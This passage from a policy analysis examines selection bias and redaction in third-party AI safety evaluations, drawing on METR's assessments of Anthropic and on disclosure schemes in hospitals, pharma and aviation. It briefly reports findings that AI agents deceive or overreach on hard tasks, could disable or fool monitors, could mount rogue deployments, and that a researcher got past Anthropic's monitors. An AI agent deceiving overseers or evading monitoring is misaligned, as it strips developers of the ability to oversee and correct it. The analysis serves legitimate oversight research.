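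### Which of the pilot's conclusions apply to other companies?

If the four participants are more careful than other developers, bad news about them should generalize better than good news. But METR's conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence, so some generalize better than others.

| METR's conclusion about the four companies | Does it apply to less careful companies? |
|---|---|
| Agents routinely deceive or overreach on hard tasks | Probably, if those companies train their agents in similar ways |
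| Monitoring varies in quality, and agents might disable or fool it | Probably, if their agents are capable enough |
| Monitoring catches many instances of harmful behavior | Not necessarily, since they may monitor less |
| The best models need written reasoning for hard tasks | Only if their models have a similar design |
| No known case of an agent acting egregiously to gain long-term power | Very weak evidence, since METR had no inside access |
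| Agents can't make a rogue deployment highly robust | Not necessarily, since their security may be worse |

The monitoring result is especially worrying because the METR researcher did the work at Anthropic, which had the highest score in every round of the AI Safety Index. If a person could get past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, companies with lower scores probably have similar gaps. The result isn't evidence that Anthropic's monitors are worse than those at Google, Meta or OpenAI, because METR reported no equivalent exercise at those companies.

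METR's statement about power-seeking depends on what the participants noticed and chose to share. METR based it on public reports, incidents that companies had reported privately, and its own tests. Suppose there was a 20% chance that an agent at a given company had made a serious attempt to gain power. If the company would notice half of such attempts and tell METR about 80% of the ones it noticed, then hearing of none lowers the chance only to 13%. For a company that shared no information with METR, the chance stays at 20%.

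The finding about written reasoning has a firmer basis, because METR obtained information about the models' architecture and ran its own tests of how well they perform without written reasoning. But METR also relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which outsiders would find hard to check. METR's reassurance assumes that monitors can read the models' reasoning. If a company outside the study built a model that could do long chains of reasoning internally, its monitors would miss much of that reasoning.

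The reassurance was also temporary, even for the participants, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### How fast is research at Anthropic speeding up?

In November METR published a much closer study of one company, Anthropic, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. If the effect is large, each model may help build its successor faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

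Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

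METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
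| Alternative ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

METR's overall judgment applies to clearly specified tasks, and METR said a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Brinsa adds that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive.

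METR offered two possible reasons why including other developers' models gives a lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The figure of 1.4 doesn't show how much AI is speeding up research at those companies, because METR had no comparable access to them. If Anthropic gave METR access partly because it had something striking to show, its rate may not be typical.

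Benchmark scores for unreleased models strengthened the evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) that someone who looks only at public models could argue that one model brought a single jump and that the pace has otherwise not changed. The internal models make this much harder to believe because they continue the faster trend. A study that leaves out unreleased models has missing data, which in this case would have hidden some of the acceleration.

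METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR based this guess on more than the benchmark scores, but the guess was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls had their own selection problem, since enthusiastic users may have been more likely to vote. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up a long training run.

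### Published conclusions, redacted evidence

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, given in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

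METR had seen the evidence, so these redactions didn't change its estimate, but they prevent anyone else from checking whether the evidence supports it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and according to Brinsa, the METR team was not unanimous. Outside experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, made a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* before the assessment came out. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

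The published evidence could be biased in either direction. If Anthropic removed only details that would help competitors, it probably removed some of the best evidence that its methods work, so the evidence for acceleration would look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz reads the report this way. But Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to future progress. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check this without the redacted analysis.

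METR has sometimes been able to reassure readers about redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the report with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. Brinsa notes that in the 2026 assessment, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

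#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

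The public statement may have been accurate, but a trusting reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. Grossman's argument about vague labels on boxes of apples suggests a higher figure. If a high figure is alarming, a company with a figure of 1.2 has good reason to publish it, so a company that says only "below 2" is probably close to 2, as Anthropic was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed.

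### METR's new terms and Parliament's request

METR had set out its approach to transparency in these assessments on October 14, 2026. Under the terms of the November study, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information.

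The November report discloses redactions better than the pilot, in which METR mentioned only those it considered highly relevant. Readers of the November report know that most of the key evidence is missing, so they can give its conclusions less weight if they don't trust METR's judgment. But Anthropic could still remove as much non-public information as it wanted.

A day after METR set out its approach, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic would still withhold some information from the public because it could help malicious actors or competitors. The arrangement helps METR understand more of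 what Anthropic knows, but how much the public learns depends on what METR is allowed to publish.

The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade soon asked to see the rest. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on November 27. He wanted the full report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

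Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share with the committee. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." The letter gave one general reason for all the redactions and did not discuss them individually.

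Byrne (2026) replied later that day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding material from publication, but doesn't rule out showing it privately to a committee that has to scrutinize the risks.

This request tests Anthropic's stated reason more directly than the first one did. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so a confidential copy would help competitors only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk, so a refusal would not prove that the redacted evidence is worse than the published conclusions. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could check whether the evidence supports METR's account, though it would probably need technical advisers. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would have a second opinion on it.

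## Does publicly naming non-participants make them take part?

Unlike a parliamentary committee, researchers cannot demand evidence that a company has withheld, but they can publicly name the companies that refused to cooperate and hope that embarrassment persuades them to take part next time. A naming scheme is a public list, score or grade that shows which companies did not take part or did badly. It may persuade more companies to take part, which should reduce selection bias. It may also persuade companies to behave more safely, which is valuable but does not fill gaps in the data. Most studies of naming schemes measure only one of these effects.

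### Three ways to treat a silent company

An evaluator can list the companies that did not answer, give them a low grade by default, or grade them on public evidence. The earlier disclosure model shows how each design changes what a company gains by not answering. Companies' scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and taking part reduces a company's payoff by 0.1.

Suppose no list names the silent companies, and half of readers don't notice which companies are missing. Those readers value a silent company at 1/2, while the other half correctly value it at T/2, where T is again the threshold for answering. Setting T − 0.1 equal to the average of 1/2 and T/2 gives T = 0.47, so 47% of companies stay silent. If a list makes every reader notice the missing companies, the share falls to 20%, as in the original example with a cost of 0.1. A list can't reduce it further, because it doesn't lower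 the cost of answering.

A default grade replaces readers' own estimate of a silent company with the evaluator's. If readers believe a grade of 0, every company with a score above 0.1 gains by answering, and only 10% stay silent. Their average score is 0.05, so the grade is slightly too harsh. It can be much too harsh if costs differ. A company with a score of 0.5 and a cost of 0.6 would stay silent and accept the 0, and readers would wrongly think it was one of the most dangerous.

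If the evaluator grades every company on public evidence, a company gains by answering only if its answers would raise that grade by more than 0.1. Suppose three companies deserve 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and their public records earn them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.85. Only the second company answers, because the first would lower its grade by answering and the third would raise its grade by only 0.05. This design may get fewer answers than a default grade would, but each refusal does less damage because researchers still have an estimate for every company.

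### Leapfrog's hospital grades

The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit founded by large employers, has tried versions of all three designs. It grades hospitals from A to F twice a year, using its voluntary survey and data that hospitals must report to the federal government. Healthcare Brew's *This spring's Leapfrog ratings came with a caveat* (2026) describes how its treatment of hospitals that don't answer the survey has changed. Leapfrog used to fill in their missing answers with outside data or, where there was none, with the average score of similar hospitals. In fall 2024 it began using the lowest score of any participating hospital instead. Since May 2026 it has given these hospitals no grade, and according to Twenter it marks them with a red "Declined to Respond" notice.

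The 2024 rule applied to only four of up to 32 measures. Leapfrog adopted it to encourage hospitals to complete the survey, according to Stet News' *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026). Five Florida hospitals owned by the Tenet Healthcare chain received Ds and Fs, still did not complete the survey, and sued Leapfrog in April 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge, Donald Middlebrooks, found the rule "deceptive and unfair" under Florida law and ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades.

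The low grades did hurt the hospitals. Southwick (2026) reports in *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards* that the judge noted a decline in walk-in patients at all five. The hospitals still sued instead of completing the questionnaire. At the trial, a lawyer for Leapfrog argued that they were withholding their safety data "because it is not good."

Other ratings support that suspicion. The federal government gave four of the five hospitals one star and the fifth two stars. A ranking run by the Mayo Clinic put three of them in the bottom 10% of hospitals nationally and the other two in the bottom 12% and 20%. The default scores may therefore have been roughly right for these hospitals, even though Leapfrog had no survey answers from them. But hospitals that go to court over a failing grade are not a fair sample of the 450 that Leapfrog left ungraded in May. Some of the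 others may lack the staff to complete the survey. Kato notes that it takes time, expertise and resources, and that hospitals without them may be less likely to respond.

The Leapfrog Group (2026) announced in July that participation was the highest in its 26-year history, with ratings for more than 2,400 hospitals. It gave part of the credit to regional business coalitions that urge local hospitals to take part. Leapfrog had already stopped using low default scores, which suggests that those scores were not the main reason hospitals took part.

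The red notice does not seem to have persuaded many holdouts to take part, though. Leapfrog left 450 hospitals ungraded in May, and *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports 447 without a grade in November. These figures are only suggestive, because there is no comparison group and the two sets of hospitals may differ. Some hospitals may also have answered because they expected the low default scores to return. Leapfrog has appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026) requires the last brief by December 18.

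The case also shows that default grades carry a legal risk. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reports that Middlebrooks objected to Leapfrog presenting its grades as a full and accurate picture of safety, and thought it was partly trying to coerce hospitals into taking part for its own financial benefit. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, replied that rating organizations commonly fill gaps this way and that its whole expert panel had backed the change, and warned that the ruling would let any business sue over a bad rating. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that in November Florida's attorney general sued both Leapfrog and Binder over the failing scores. A notice that a hospital declined to respond should be easier to defend, because it states a fact and makes no claim about safety.

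### Investors who ask for climate data

CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, also gives an F to companies that do not respond or provide too little information. In 2022 more than 29,500 companies got an F, according to Insurance Journal's *'Far Too Many' Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022). Just over 330 made the A list. An F is probably not very embarrassing when tens of thousands of other companies have one.

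CDP therefore also runs a yearly campaign in which investors write to companies that have not disclosed and ask them to do so. Investors have also named companies publicly, as Murray reports in *Top investors publish list of companies*. The table combines 2020 results from CDP Turkey, 2022 results from CDP, and 2023 results from European Pensions' *Companies twice as likely to publish sustainability data after investor engagement*.

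| Year | Companies contacted | Companies that disclosed | Likelihood compared with companies not contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,025 | 206 (20%) | – |
| 2022 | 1,466 | 388 (26%) | 2.3 times |
| 2023 | 1,590 | 317 (20%) | 2.2 times |

If 26% is 2.3 times the normal rate, about 11% of the companies contacted in 2022 would have disclosed anyway, and the campaign would have brought in another 15%. Nearly three quarters still did not disclose. The effect seems to last, since about 90% of the companies that disclosed when asked in 2021 did so again in 2022, according to edie.

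The true effect may be smaller, because the investors chose which companies to contact and could have picked those most likely to agree. The comparison also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of a personal request. Private requests can work well by themselves. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a randomized experiment by Maruani and colleagues in which researchers with overdue drug trials got an e-mail reminder. Six months later, without anyone being named, 24% of those trials had posted results, 1.7 times the 14% rate among the others. Much of CDP's success may therefore come from who is asking rather than from the public list.

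### Drug companies and overdue trials

A warning before publication can also change what companies do. In *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019) tested a ranking called the Good Pharma Scorecard on 12 of the 20 largest drug companies. They used public evidence to score how well each company shared its trial data with outside researchers, then sent each company the data behind its score and gave it 30 days to correct errors or improve its policies.

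The median score rose from 63% to 80%, and the number of companies with full marks rose from three to four. Of the nine companies with room to improve, three changed their policies. AstraZeneca promised to report each year how many data requests it had received and their outcomes, Novartis added deadlines for sharing data, and Gilead expanded its policy substantially. Miller and colleagues could not confirm that Gilead was responding to its score, and they had no comparison group. Three of the five elements in the score concern a company's written policy, so a company could gain 20 points by adding a deadline to it. The study did not test whether outside researchers then found it easier to get data.

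The scorecard didn't need the companies' cooperation, and neither does a public website that tracks clinical trials with overdue results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 4,209 trials in the official registry that American law required to report results by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. On-time reporting had not improved since July 2018, even though anyone could look up which companies and universities were breaking the law.

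More recent pressure has not achieved much either. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, used the tracker to contact 39 sponsors with many missing results. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months, and that some sponsors got worse.

Naming seems to work better when an authority follows up. TranspariMED describes the case of Acceleron, a small biotech company whose trial results were nearly three years overdue. The FDA sent it a preliminary warning, but the results were still missing eight months later. In April 2021 the agency issued its first public notice of noncompliance, which gave Acceleron 30 days to report or face possible fines. The company submitted the results the next day. This is only one case, and the threat of a fine may have mattered more than the publicity.

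Europe had a similar tracker but a better outcome. The share of due trials with results in the EU register rose from 50% in 2018 to 84% in a later count, according to *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*. Campaigners had used the tracker to get policymakers involved. In January 2019, for example, a House of Commons committee wrote to British universities telling them to comply by that summer (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022, *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*). The two registers differ in other ways, so the contrast does not prove that political pressure caused the better outcome, but it is consistent with what happened at Acceleron.

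### Publicity about unsafe workplaces and pollution

The best evidence that publicity changes behavior comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff were probably much like those fined just below it, except for the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this similarity to measure how a press release affected other workplaces nearby.

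Workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers later had 73% fewer violations, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's 2017 working paper of the same title reported the same 73% drop but estimated that a press release was equivalent to at least 40 inspections, so the number of equivalent inspections is much less certain than the drop in violations.

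The working paper also found that compliance improved only where labor unions were strong, which suggests that employers were mainly worried about how workers would react. Customers may sometimes matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's violations.

This is an effect on performance. OSHA doesn't need an employer's permission to inspect, so the study can't show whether publicity would persuade a company to volunteer for an inspection. Publicity could even discourage companies from volunteering if inspectors were likely to find something embarrassing.

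Public lists of toxic emissions have the same limitation, and the evidence cited here about them is weaker. The chemical plants that King and Lenox studied cut their emissions by nearly half, but all of them had to report, so there are no unnamed plants to compare them with. New technology or stricter pollution rules could explain part of the fall.

### Naming in AI

The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both publicly name the companies that did not cooperate, but participation has risen for the safety survey and fallen for the transparency reports. Naming alone can't explain either trend, because the safety survey also became shorter and the transparency questions became harder.

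Both projects now grade at least some non-participants on public evidence, which gives a company with a good public record little reason to do the extra work of participating. Anthropic, for example, did not write a transparency report in 2025 but still outscored four companies that did.

Leapfrog's 2024 rule would work badly with so few companies. Among the companies that answered the July 2026 safety survey, Z.ai had the lowest score, 0.88. All four that did not answer scored lower on public evidence, so giving them the lowest participant's score by default would have raised their grades, Mistral's from 0.33 to 0.88. The rule is harsh only if at least one very weak company takes part.

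#### Avoiding last place

Wan and colleagues noticed that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored in 2025 were all in the middle of the transparency index. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, a company faces less pressure when weaker companies are added to the ranking. Meta's score fell by about half between 2024 and 2025, but Meta stayed out of the bottom group because Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored lower. A fixed minimum standard would avoid this problem, because a company could not meet it just by outscoring others.

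Five companies in one year are not much evidence for this theory. Business models could also explain the pattern, since the three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. That explanation would still support the idea that companies disclose more when their customers care.

#### The European Union's list of signatories

The European Commission publishes a list of the companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so readers can work out which have not. The first list, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had publicly refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. No major Chinese developer had signed.

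The list is a poor test of whether naming companies makes them take part, because signing also gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signing is also a weak predictor of whether a company will cooperate with other studies. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 safety index had signed at least the safety chapter. Three of those five answered the index survey, as did two of the four that had not signed.

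Meta still disclosed more after refusing to sign the code. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Those deadlines are a more likely cause than the list, since a company can't avoid the law by declining to sign a code. Mistral signed the whole code but came last in the July 2026 index, which recommends that it publish a full safety framework. The signatories led on the transparency index mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies.

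### Objections to naming

Naming non-participants may lead companies to send answers that are technically complete but contain little information. If any reply keeps a company off the list, the easiest way to avoid embarrassment is to send a vague one. Participation then rises while the researcher learns almost nothing new, and the selection bias is harder to see because no company appears to be missing. CDP tries to prevent this by giving an F for insufficient information as well as for silence. An AI evaluator could apply the same rule to each question and report, for example, that a company answered 20 of 35, rather than listing it as a participant.

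A scheme can also penalize companies that measure themselves honestly. A study described by Medical Xpress (2017) found that under an older Leapfrog formula, hospitals gained little by reporting high scores but risked much lower grades by reporting imperfect ones. A hospital that looked for problems and admitted to some could do worse than one that never filled in the survey. Similarly, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about the timing of its external tests, it received criticism that more secretive companies avoided.

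Grades alone can't easily solve this problem. To make sure an honest company never does worse than a silent one, the evaluator has to grade silence at least as harshly as the worst honest answer. This is close to what Leapfrog did in 2024, and the judge found it deceptive because it presented missing data as poor safety. An evaluator could instead publish a range for each silent company, from the grade it would get if all the missing answers were bad to the grade if they were all good. The bottom of the range would embarrass the company while still being accurate.

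Naming may have no effect on companies that don't depend on their reputation with the scheme's readers. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have never answered the safety survey. Nationality alone doesn't explain who answers, because Z.ai, which is also Chinese, has answered all four surveys, while the American company xAI has stopped answering and the French company Mistral has never answered. The effect of naming probably depends on whether a company's customers, investors or staff read the index and care about it. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it privately may not care much about its developer's whistleblower policy.

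For research inside companies, the most serious objection to naming non-participants is that evaluators could lose access. In 2023 several hospitals stopped taking part in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings because they disagreed with the method. METR avoided comparing companies in its 2026 pilot, and a company might not have let it examine unreleased models if it had planned to rank the results. The risk is much smaller for an index based on public documents. It may therefore be best if the organizations that publicly criticize companies for refusing are not the ones that need access.

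This division also has a drawback, because the evaluator may be the only one who knows that a company declined a private invitation. An outside group can't name the company unless somebody reveals the refusal.

### When should naming work?

The evidence suggests naming works best when someone with power over the company acts on it. CDP's investors own shares in the companies they write to, large employers support Leapfrog, and the FDA can impose fines. The American trial tracker published equally embarrassing information, but for years nobody enforced the law behind it. For AI companies, pressure is most likely to come from business customers who ask for survey answers before signing a contract, from investors, and from staff with good job offers elsewhere.

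Naming non-participants should also work better when most comparable companies already take part, so that the few that refuse stand out, and when taking part requires little work and reveals no secrets. Answering a whistleblower survey requires much less work and reveals much less than providing a month of access to an unreleased model. Naming is therefore more likely to fill gaps in questionnaires than to bring new companies into studies like METR's.

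Nobody has properly tested whether public naming makes AI companies take part. A good test would invite every company but randomly choose which ones to warn that refusals will be made public. The small number of companies makes this difficult. Suppose researchers contacted 23 companies, as the transparency index did in 2025, and 7 of the 12 they warned took part, compared with 3 of the 11 they did not. The warning would appear to have doubled the participation rate, but even if it had no effect, a gap at least that large in the warning's favor would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

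Researchers could learn more by randomizing questions instead of companies. Each company would get the same survey, with a random half of the questions marked to show that the evaluator will publish the names of companies that skip them. Nine companies and 35 questions would give 315 observations, though not fully independent ones, because a company that ignores the survey skips every question. The experiment could show whether naming gets companies that already take part to answer more questions, but not whether it brings in companies that refuse.

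## Which rules would make findings representative, and when must reporting be compulsory?

An evaluator who can't persuade every company to take part can still show readers what is missing. The five rules below need no new law, but the stricter ones may discourage companies from taking part. The drawbacks listed in the table are rough judgments, because nobody has tested these rules on AI companies.

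| Rule | Gap it addresses | Likely cost in participation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the invitation list and the questions in advance | Companies that don't take part, and findings the evaluator leaves out | Low |
| Report every refusal and exit | Companies that don't take part or that withdraw | High, if companies see their results before deciding |
| Fix the required contents | Models and questions a company doesn't cover, and tests nobody ran | Grows with the length of the list |
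| State what redactions affect | Results the company removes | Low |
| Report bounds for the whole target group | None, but readers see how much the missing companies matter | None |

Publishing the invitation list stops an evaluator from changing the target group afterward. Suppose an evaluator invites nine developers from three continents and only four accept, all of them American. Without a public list, the evaluator could call the study a survey of "leading American developers" and report that every company took part. Publishing the questions in advance, like registering a clinical trial, lets readers see whether the final report omits any.

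Reporting every exit is the hardest rule for companies to accept. Suppose an evaluator invites 20 companies and ten join, two of which have a serious weakness. If one of those two leaves and its exit goes unreported, as in the earlier example, the evaluator reports a rate of 11% (one company in nine) instead of the true 20%. If the evaluator will name any company that leaves, perhaps only five join, but all five stay and the evaluator correctly reports 20% (one in five). The stricter rule gives the better estimate here, provided that the companies it deters are no worse than the rest.

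But the more lenient rule gives narrower bounds if the invitation list is public. Readers then know that 11 of the 20 companies supplied no result, so the number with the weakness is between 1 and 12. Under the strict rule, 15 are missing and the range is 1 to 16. An evaluator could therefore name every company without a result but not say which refused and which left. Companies that left would keep some privacy, and readers could still calculate the bounds. Another compromise is to let companies leave without explanation until the evaluator starts testing, and have the evaluator report any later exit.

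The rules should specify which model to test. An evaluator could ask every participant for results from the same short set of tests, run on the most capable model its staff were using on a given date. It could also ask for a list of all the other safety tests the company ran that year, which would show how many results the company chose from. Long requirements drive busy companies away, so a few compulsory questions and a longer optional part would probably work better than one long form. The evaluator should then compare companies only on the compulsory part.

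Other evaluators could copy METR's approach to redactions. In both its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR promised to describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in a table or at the relevant point in the text. Evaluators could go further and state what they would have concluded from the published evidence alone. Any difference from their actual conclusions would show readers how much those conclusions depend on unpublished evidence.

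### Should evaluators publish evidence or only conclusions?

Readers can learn from these rules what is missing, but the rules don't specify how much of the remaining evidence an evaluator should publish. Cotra argued in September 2026 that evaluators should publish as much of it as possible. Many proposals at the time called for outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead form hypotheses about the risk and find ways to test them, as scientists do.

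Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. AI companies could learn how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help decide what the safety standards should be. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly one.

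Publishing the evidence behind a conclusion also helps with selection bias. If an evaluator explains which attacks a participant's monitor caught and why, readers can ask whether another company's monitor has the same features. They learn nothing about other companies if the evaluator says only that the participant's monitoring is adequate.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its report included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

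Companies argue that they can show evaluators far more if some of it stays confidential. Anthropic cites computing power and training methods as examples of commercially sensitive information, and says that other safety information could help malicious actors. It therefore wants evaluators to examine this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, six METR staff have received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can ask them to remove certain categories of information.

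Access like this should reduce two kinds of selection, because evaluators can examine models the company did not choose for them and run tests the company never ran, but it does not address redaction. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence a few weeks earlier. Another source told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

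The companies were also discussing whether to stop evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. A ban would reduce the risk of leaks but make industry-wide studies harder, because no single team could apply the same standard to several companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

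Cotra and the companies disagree most directly about sharing evidence with competitors. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's evidence, while Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers. The conflict is smaller for monitoring than for research methods, because details of how a company catches misbehaving agents would mostly make its competitors safer, whereas details of how it speeds up research would help them build more powerful models. An evaluator could therefore agree in advance to publish nearly all the evidence about monitoring and incidents, and accept more redaction on research methods.

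Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes the number and combined assets of "problem banks" every quarter without naming them. That number has no selection bias because every insured bank has to let the examiners in. An AI company, however, can still refuse to be evaluated, and it chooses its own evaluator.

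### Pooling data without names

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a program that airlines have no legal duty to join. Its members operate about 99% of US commercial airline flights, according to the FAA. Airlines contribute data from flight recorders and voluntary safety reports from their staff. MITRE, a nonprofit, holds the data, removes identifying details and looks for hazards across the industry. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't see another airline's record. FAA rules also generally prevent the agency from using the flight data to punish an airline, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

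The disclosure models help explain why anonymity can reduce selection bias. In a public study, a company with a low score loses more by taking part than one with a high score. In an anonymous pool, scores don't affect reputations, so a company joins if what it learns is worth more than the burden of supplying data. If these benefits and burdens are unrelated to safety, the members will be typical of the industry. They may be related, though, because less safe companies have more to learn. That may be one reason why dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care.

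Anonymity is harder with so few AI companies. If two companies pool their incident counts, each can subtract its own from the total and learn the other's. With more companies, one technique can at least hide the individual counts from whoever adds them up. Suppose three companies had 2, 5 and 8 incidents. The first adds a secret random number, say 713, to its count and passes 715 to the second. The second adds 5 and passes on 720, and the third adds 8 and returns 728. The first company subtracts 713 and announces a total of 15. The first and third companies could still work out the second's count by sharing the numbers they sent and received, and the method can't detect a company that lies.

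The six AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the forum says this led to concrete safety improvements in its first year. Cotra, however, says private sharing between AI companies has proved very difficult in practice. The forum's members also don't publish industry totals from what they share. To inform the public, they would need more members and an organization like MITRE to hold the data and publish figures for the whole group.

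Even a nearly complete pool of data is useful only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found more than 15,000 close encounters between airplanes and helicopters there in existing flight data covering just over three years. Airlines must also report accidents, which the board investigates, so aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports for its most serious events.

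### Paying companies to report

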